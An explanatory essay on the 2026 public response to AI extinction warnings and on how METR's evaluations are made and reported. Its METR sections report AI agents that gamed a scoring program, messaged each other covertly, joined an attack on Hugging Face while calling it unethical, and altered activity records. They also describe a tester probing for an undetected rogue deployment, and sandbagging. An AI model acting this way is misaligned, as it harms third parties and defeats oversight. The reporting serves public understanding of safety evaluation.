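On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from a large body of text and other data. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he had been at Anthropic for four months.

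In a seven-post thread, he wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives and senior researchers used moderate language with the press but expressed fear in private. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces his explanation of why they continued. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He did not think the industry was on course to prevent a global race, and said that preventing one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

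In interviews, he added two qualifications that were missing from his first post. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was perhaps to hack into infrastructure and cause a lot of damage. His fear concerned future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, as Mint reports, but he expected that the pressure to win would eventually lead companies to cut corners.

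paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread at 169 million views by September 13, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. The figure later passed 170 million. One person can account for several views, so the number of people who read the post was smaller.

Others had said much the same before. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 over safety concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders left OpenAI, and Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in the company's ability to make responsible decisions. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril from AI and other risks. Some of these departures made the news, but none had a comparable effect.

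Nobody knows why Coxon's did. Noahpinion, Noah Smith's economics newsletter, suggests that the public had just seen AI solve a famous problem in mathematics, that the attack on Hugging Face had made rogue agents seem real, or that people had noticed how much better the systems had become. Understanding AI also mentions the steady news since early summer about companies struggling to control their agents, and existing anger about data centres, the huge buildings that house the computers AI runs on. These explanations are compatible, and all were proposed after the event.

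Under the threshold model, it is also possible that Coxon said nothing more persuasive than Saunders or Sharma did. By September, a few more people may have been ready to repeat such a warning after hearing it once, and their reaction may have been enough to bring in the next group. If so, a campaign that copied Coxon's wording at a different time might achieve very little.

### Did the post create common knowledge or only attention?

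The post probably created some common knowledge among AI researchers. Many already knew that their colleagues were worried, and surveys had shown for years that researchers took the risk of extinction seriously. But Coxon described a workplace where people spoke more frankly in private than in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". After that, an Anthropic employee could no longer easily assume that the fear was a private matter or that her managers would be surprised to hear it.

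The wider public also saw the news in places where they knew others would see it. Coxon appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. X displays the number of views beside each post, so later readers could see that the audience was very large. Many Americans therefore probably learned that some AI researchers were afraid and assumed that their friends had heard about it too.

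It would help people act together to know how many other voters want to slow AI down, and whether those voters would do anything about it. A voter may know that researchers are frightened and still not know this. Nobody measured what voters believed about each other before and after Coxon's resignation, so it is unknown whether those beliefs changed.

Some later behaviour looks like a threshold process. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, calls it a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had kept to themselves as they see others do so. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too quickly. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but about six came and asked questions such as how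 much time was left.

The same newsletter also gives reasons for doubt. Most of the AI company employees who speak publicly about extinction have already left their jobs, and thezvi attributes this mainly to social pressure inside the companies. If everyone there now knows that everyone else is worried, ignorance of their colleagues' views can't be the main reason they stay quiet. They may fear for their careers, or think that speaking out would make no difference. The lawmakers who crowded into Soares's meeting may have wanted information about a story in the news without knowing or caring what their colleagues thought.

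### Why a worried majority can be easy to ignore

Salience, or how highly people rank an issue, is easier to measure. David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, asks Americans about 39 issues. In early 2026 AI ranked 29th, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). After Coxon resigned, Shor wrote that AI's salience had increased as much in one week as in the whole previous year, reaching 22nd place, about level with crime. Shor's figures do not separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of other AI news at the time.

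A politician can safely disappoint voters on an issue they rank low. Suppose 70% of a district's voters want stricter rules for AI, but nearly all of them choose candidates based on prices, health care or immigration. Their representative would lose almost no votes by opposing the rules. Supporting them, however, could lead a technology investor who cares about AI above everything else to spend millions of dollars to defeat the representative. In this case, the representative risks more by supporting the rules than by opposing them.

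Before the summer, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues for voters in the midterm elections, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. They were probably right at the time. In May, only 1% of the 1,500 likely voters in Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) chose AI as the issue Congress should make its top priority. Better information about public opinion would have given these offices little reason to act.

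Making AI a bigger issue for voters may also do little to reduce catastrophic risk. Shor found that 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, while 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. His firm advises politicians to present AI as part of an economy that voters already consider rigged. A candidate could follow this advice, win on a promise to protect jobs, and never mention pathogens or loss of control.

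In The Argument, an American magazine, the pollster Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters who do not see the effects in their own lives. Opinion can change quickly once they do. Yank-Jacobs worries that this may take a crisis. That would be a serious problem for any policy that has to be in place before the crisis.

### What companies, lawmakers and voters did

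The most striking response came from the heads of the companies that Coxon and others had criticised. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. His September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", argued that companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and proposed three steps towards a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed.

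Noahpinion considers the chief executives' stated preference for a slowdown strong evidence that their fear is sincere, because a slowdown would let smaller competitors catch up. It is weaker evidence about what they will do. Amodei's plan, as paddo points out, was still to keep building. Anthropic had also employed many people who believed in the danger long before September, and had kept building. Each chief executive now knows that the others say they would prefer to go more slowly, and knows that the others know this too, but none of them can be sure that the others are actually slowing down.

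Lawmakers began asking for meetings and holding hearings. A Senate subcommittee heard from the president of METR, Daniel Kokotajlo, and others about attacks by AI agents. An observer quoted in thezvi thought that the senators of both parties understood recursive self-improvement surprisingly well. He said they all wanted new legislation and tougher legal liability for AI developers, and that one asked whether they should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal. The observer was pleased and may have summarized the hearing generously, and the senators who chose to attend were probably more concerned than the rest. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Regulators could act without waiting for Congress. The Federal Trade Commission investigated Anthropic and OpenAI, and California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena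 about the Hugging Face attack.

The midterm elections on November 3 gave voters their first chance to respond. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger about data centres helped them in important races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigns that used voters' unease about data centres. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centre construction.

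Two political groups had spent heavily on opposite sides of the argument about regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| Group | Position | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, funded partly by Anthropic | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future, funded by technology investors and executives | Lighter federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

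Leading the Future's higher success rate does not mean that voters preferred its position, because it supported many candidates in safe seats and some who had barely mentioned AI. Its best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives. Public First spent $15 million on his side and lost. But the contest then mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after his own staff protested.

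It is harder to tell how much AI mattered to ordinary voters. In exit polls, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. This seems to contradict Shor's ranking, but voters can call a dozen issues a major factor, whereas a ranking requires them to put some issues above others. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was evenly divided on data centres in September 2025 and opposed to them by the time of the campaign. Voters who oppose data centres because of noise or electricity prices may not have thought about extinction.

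Still, some winning candidates spoke about the risk. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia complained in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own products risked human extinction. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House. Representative Greg Casar, who became convinced of the danger after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that the new House majority had to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

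Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and the president can veto whatever passes. Opponents need to win at only one of these stages to stop a bill. The elections made it riskier for politicians to ignore AI, but they did not create a majority for any particular law.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Some advocates think that governments already know enough to reduce the risk and simply do not want to badly enough. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay that appeared before Coxon's resignation, gives the example of checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The US government's own AI plan mentioned such screening, but it was still not compulsory. The essay divides policymakers into four levels:

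- Level 0: they know that serious people see a major problem.
- Level 1: they are convinced that the risk is real.
- Level 2: they actively work to reduce it.
- Level 3: they do so even at some cost to themselves.

The essay's figures suggest that most have a long way to go. Forty current members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, and only about three had reached Level 3. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. The word "takeover" appeared in one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. This last count probably understates how many submissions discussed the danger, because an organisation can describe it in other words.

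The essay concludes that further effort would do more good in advocacy than in research. Its author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The conclusion is most convincing for misuse, where measures such as DNA screening already exist and need only a law requiring them. It is less convincing for loss of control over a future superintelligence. Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system, and political will cannot implement a method that nobody has invented. The essay responds that political will can give researchers time to find one.

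In a well-known study, ten minutes of careful discussion on voters' doorsteps changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. The essay therefore recommends that several independent people make the same case to policymakers repeatedly. A single briefing or film would be unlikely to take anyone from Level 0 to Level 3.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that making AI a major public issue could make policy worse. Once an issue is prominent, politicians attach it to whatever they already care about, such as corporate power or the cost of living. Support for a law then depends much more on the public's mood about those things than on whether the law would work. Leicht believes safety rules for the most capable models need technical precision, and he would prefer that experts and industry agree on them quietly. He accepts that public pressure is effective at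 blocking bad proposals and that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution, are impossible without it.

The midterms support part of this argument, since voters punished the AI industry mainly over data centres, and restricting where companies build does nothing to make a model controllable. But quiet compromise works only if the industry is willing to compromise. Leicht acknowledges the objection that companies will spend heavily to prevent regulation, and some of their investors and executives did so in the campaign against Bores. He also admits that delaying the public's say on such an important subject troubles him.

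### Can public opinion stop a race?

A harder objection is that a company or country that slows down alone will fall behind, whatever the public wants. Whether common knowledge could help depends on whether competitors would slow down if they trusted one another to do the same.

If every company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, they face a coordination problem like that of the couple in the department store. Public commitments would help, as would inspections that let each company confirm what the others were doing. Amodei's essay and the replies to it suggest that at least some executives see the situation this way.

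If each company would secretly prefer to continue while its rivals stopped, the problem is closer to one the philosopher David Hume described. Two farmers need each other's help with the harvest, but their corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later knows that if she helps first, her neighbour will have nothing more to gain from her and will not return the favour. So she refuses, and both lose part of their crop. Each farmer expects no help from the other because both understand their situation. For AI companies in this position, shared knowledge of the danger would not be enough. They would need a law with penalties that made it unprofitable to continue, which voters can demand from their own government.

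No government can pass such a law for the whole world. Noahpinion considers it entirely reasonable to worry that Chinese companies would overtake American ones that slowed down, since the American lead is small. One senator at the hearing thought there was not really a race, because the Chinese government would stop any AI that threatened its control. Another disagreed, saying that China was not concerned with human life.

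80,000 Hours argues that public pressure could help even in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue it, and they need extremely complex machines made in a handful of factories and kept in enormous buildings at known locations. If AI risk became one of Americans' top two or three priorities, their government could easily stop its own companies from building it. It could then share its evidence with China, offer concessions in return for restraint, or threaten to resume the race. The article mentions sabotage as a last resort but does not discuss how China might retaliate. A campaign that led to sabotage between nuclear powers could create a new danger. An agreement would be safer, but each government would need a reliable way to check that the other was keeping it.

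## What do evaluators such as METR find, and what happens to it on the way to the public?

Voters and lawmakers can judge how dangerous AI is only if someone outside the AI companies examines what the companies are building. METR does this by measuring AI models, investigating incidents and assessing the risk that the models pose. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center in California, and became a separate non-profit in 2023. Most people learn of METR's findings from headlines, which often reduce a range to a single number and omit words such as "plausibly".

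### Measurements, risk assessments and investigations

METR's measurements sometimes contradict the impressions of the people involved. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were speeding them up. METR also gave a small set of the same tasks to an AI agent, whose code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. The trial tested early-2025 tools in one setting, so it is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. But it is still a good reason to be wary of people's estimates of how much faster AI makes them.

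The risk assessments are newer. In late 2025, METR set a goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's pilot for this, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text a model produces while it works through a problem.

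In its *Progress Report March - June 2026*, METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. METR did not claim that any agents had done so, and a "minimal" deployment is not the takeover that a lay reader might imagine.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* retells this for a general audience. It opens with a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for a way to launch a rogue deployment undetected. It then goes through motive, opportunity and means, as a detective story would. The scene is memorable and makes an abstract risk easy to picture, but a human tester's success would show weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, not whether Claude would try the same thing. The title also omits the word "minimal" from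 its question about whether AIs can "already start 'rogue deployments'".

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR calculates a time horizon by starting with how long people take to do tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For some tasks, especially long ones, it has only an estimate of how long a person would need.

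METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and records which ones it completes. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, with a gradual decline in between. To describe the decline, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts any task length into a probability between 0 and 1:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. The formula uses the logarithm of task length because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. On that scale, going from one minute to two counts the same as going from four hours to eight.

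METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, for example, on its older set of tasks in late 2025. The model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is about 3.42 doublings longer than the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so *β* is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The formula then gives log-odds of −0.41 × 0.73 = −0.30, or a success rate of about 43%.

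| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5's estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The one-hour and eight-hour rates follow from the formula and the two horizons. The odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles, with no abrupt change at five hours.

The curve itself has critics. *β* can be hard to estimate, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a typical value of about 0.6 for other benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that publish only an overall score. With that value, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be about an hour instead of 27 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* objects that anyone who fixes *β* in this way can reproduce METR's trend from a model's overall score and the lengths of the tasks, even if the model failed the short tasks and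 solved the long ones. The same critic thinks that the relation between length and success holds only for tasks under a minute. This weakens the claim that length is what makes a task hard for AI, but newer models still solve many more of METR's tasks than older ones did.

### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

The Decoder's headline refers to "tasks lasting nearly five hours". The five hours are how long the tasks take a person, and a model that succeeds usually finishes much sooner. A reader could easily think the headline means that Claude works alone for five hours, and one of the measure's main authors lists this among the common misreadings in a note for METR.

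An employer also could not safely hand Claude every task shorter than five hours. Claude would fail about half of the tasks at that length, and some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds for Opus 4.5, but this figure is meaningless. The METR author explains that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. METR's original set had about 170 tasks in total.

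The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR's main tasks mostly involve software and research. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon for that work would be three to seven minutes. METR's main tasks are also self-contained and easy to grade, and AI companies train their models on problems of this kind. Ordinary jobs involve colleagues, unclear instructions and knowledge of what happened last year, so nobody can say with confidence what an AI system with a horizon of several months could do in an office.

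News reports tend to give the horizon to the minute, although METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author says he has no idea whether the true value is three and a half hours or six and a half. A 10% higher score is therefore little reason to announce that one company has overtaken another. The Decoder mentioned the uncertainty but also wrote that the test "only covers 14 samples", a number that probably refers to tasks within one range of lengths.

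METR's trend over several years is more reliable than any single score. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in timing them barely change the estimated rate of progress. In the original data, the horizon doubled every six to seven months. In the plain-language explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that the trend is still exponential at the 80% success rate. Progress has been faster since 2024, though a colleague of the METR author warns that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of the acceleration.

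METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models accurately. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but by May it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because a model that solves nearly all of them fails too few to show the task length at which its success rate drops. A long gap without a new record on METR's chart would therefore not be evidence that progress had stopped.

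### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to pass anyway, agents discovered how to exchange messages, and by July 11 hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

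OpenAI gave its own account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had likely carried it out. At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI also described earlier incidents during training and a breach of its own systems.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to form their own view. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so they could make it accept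 impossible tasks as solved. Agents also made small changes to about 7% of the activity records that the investigators checked. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people.

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims or those in the Black Hat talk. METR therefore may not have independently confirmed OpenAI's version of a fact that appears in both reports.

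Redwood Research also published Greenblatt's short summary of the same title (2026), which begins with the reason for the agents' behaviour: within four hours they found a universal way to cheat, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The headlines mostly left this out. The news agency AFP led with "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack", and Fortune called it a "rogue AI attack". Both are defensible, but "rogue" may suggest a machine that has rejected its instructions, whereas these agents were trying to get a passing score on a test that people had set them.

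The headline number also lacks context. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of the total, which makes the incident sound less alarming. But Wijk and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, these agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. This is probably the most important finding for someone trying to understand loss of control, and it is hard to fit into a headline about 700 agents.

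Six days were not enough to explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved like this. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts earlier. This would help the public, because journalists write most of their stories in the first few days.

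### The November report on Anthropic

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, examining internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report.

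METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. If Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year on such an index before October 2025, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean that they now gained 19 points a year, not that they had become twice as capable.

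| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising) |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lowest estimate, 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks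 that a computer can grade and might not extend to "messy" ones. The difference between the two can be large, as in METR's 2025 trial, where an agent's code passed the tests but failed human review.

Outsiders cannot see the full acceleration by comparing the products on sale. Anthropic estimated a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

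METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. People still run the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, staff reported far larger effects on their own work, about 12 times for the newest internal model. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because staff gave their answers little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The developers in METR's trial had been wrong about whether AI was helping them.

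This figure changed as it spread. Infobae reported it as a maximum, "up to 12 times", and included METR's warning. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported it as an average. It listed the figure as a key takeaway under "Employees seeing productivity boost", though it said that the numbers came from informal polls.

METR's statement about bottlenecks changed more. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or anything else would significantly hold back progress over the next twelve months, but it added that it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident. The Indian Express summarised this as "No bottlenecks". The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that there were "no clear bottlenecks in the way", and that a naive extrapolation put full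 recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. It also quoted METR's caveats at length. METR's data cover a period in which people led the research with AI assistance, so they cannot show how soon AI could do the research without people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Most headlines reported the speed and contrasted it with chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. They did not mention the reassuring finding in a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low. But METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. It did not say that the risk from the newer, unreleased models was also low.

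The review found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. The August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought it plausible that the true value was above 2. The public version left out this uncertainty before any journalist was involved. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, which is less than 2, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

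### Do such findings speed up the race?

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could give other developers a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also acknowledged that the details were commercially sensitive, which gave the company a second reason to withhold them.

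A published estimate could encourage competitors even if it gives them no roadmap. A rival that reads that Anthropic has doubled its pace by using AI in research has a reason to do the same, and a government that fears falling behind may subsidise this use of AI. The estimate may also impress investors, and the report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. A benchmark can do harm in another way, because companies can train their models to do well on it and then compete for the top score.

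But Anthropic's rivals already knew a good deal. Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and Anthropic publishes its own figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Rivals also have internal data on how much their own models help them. Voters and most lawmakers have nothing comparable. The public therefore probably learned more from METR's estimate than Anthropic's competitors did, though nobody has measured its effect on either. The objection is much stronger against publishing the methods behind the acceleration than against publishing its size.

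### A finding in two versions

For specialists, METR's main finding could read:

> As of October 2026, Anthropic is likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). Most of the current acceleration is probably attributable to the use of AI in R&D. Other causes likely contributed in late 2025. We saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, with low confidence.

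A version for lay readers could be:

> Outside experts who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimate that its AI systems are probably improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025. They would not be surprised if progress were only 30% faster, or three times as fast. They think the main reason for the speed-up is that Anthropic's researchers now use AI to help build new AI. The experts looked at tasks that are easy to mark, so AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

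| Part of the finding | What happens to it in the lay version |
|---|---|
| Progress at about twice the earlier rate | Kept |
| Range of 1.3 to 3 times | Kept in everyday words |
| Well-specified tasks | Kept, but "easy to mark" is less exact |
| AI as the main cause | Kept, with "think" for the uncertainty |
| Start of the comparison period | Lost |
| Other causes in late 2025 | Lost |
| No bottlenecks seen, with low confidence | Lost |

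Few lay readers would miss the start date. The bottlenecks matter more, because people will want to know whether the acceleration is likely to continue. The lay version could add, "The experts found nothing that would clearly stop this over the next year, but they could have missed something," and still take less than a minute to read aloud.

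## How independent are the evaluators, and should the public trust them?

Most people can't check METR's findings themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust METR. They may doubt its competence or its honesty. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologists Elliott McGinnies and Charles Ward separated these doubts by describing the writer of a persuasive text as expert or inexpert, and as trustworthy or untrustworthy. The trustworthy writer changed more minds, whether expert or not. People also doubt scientists' honesty more than their competence. In a 2025 study of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, led by Viktoria Cologna, 78% thought scientists were qualified, but only 57% thought most of them were honest.

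Listeners also consider what a speaker stands to gain. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a convicted criminal's views on the courts. He was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts but very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, which would have hurt him. An evaluator that criticises a company risks losing that company's cooperation, so its criticism is easier to believe than its praise.

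### What METR depends on

METR can enter an AI company only if the company agrees, as Mother Jones notes. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written after some people had assumed otherwise, explained that METR had piloted informal tests with several companies but had no formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR has seen far more since then, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, points out that METR warned that its set-up for testing OpenAI's o3 model could not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly.

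The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this dependence can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that, in some decisions, they took into account the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, but readers cannot tell how much milder this made the report.

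A more visible limit is redaction, which removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report on Anthropic. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Two people familiar with negotiations in early October said that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found no redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February report, but noted that it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

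METR's income comes mainly from donations. According to its own account of its funding, it takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The companies give it "significant" free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR could therefore probably buy much of the computing it needs, but it cannot buy access to unreleased models.

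Critics also look at where the donors' money came from. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares given away by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz indirectly paid for METR's work. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. METR's public list of supporters does not include his foundation Good Ventures or the affiliated grantmaker Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

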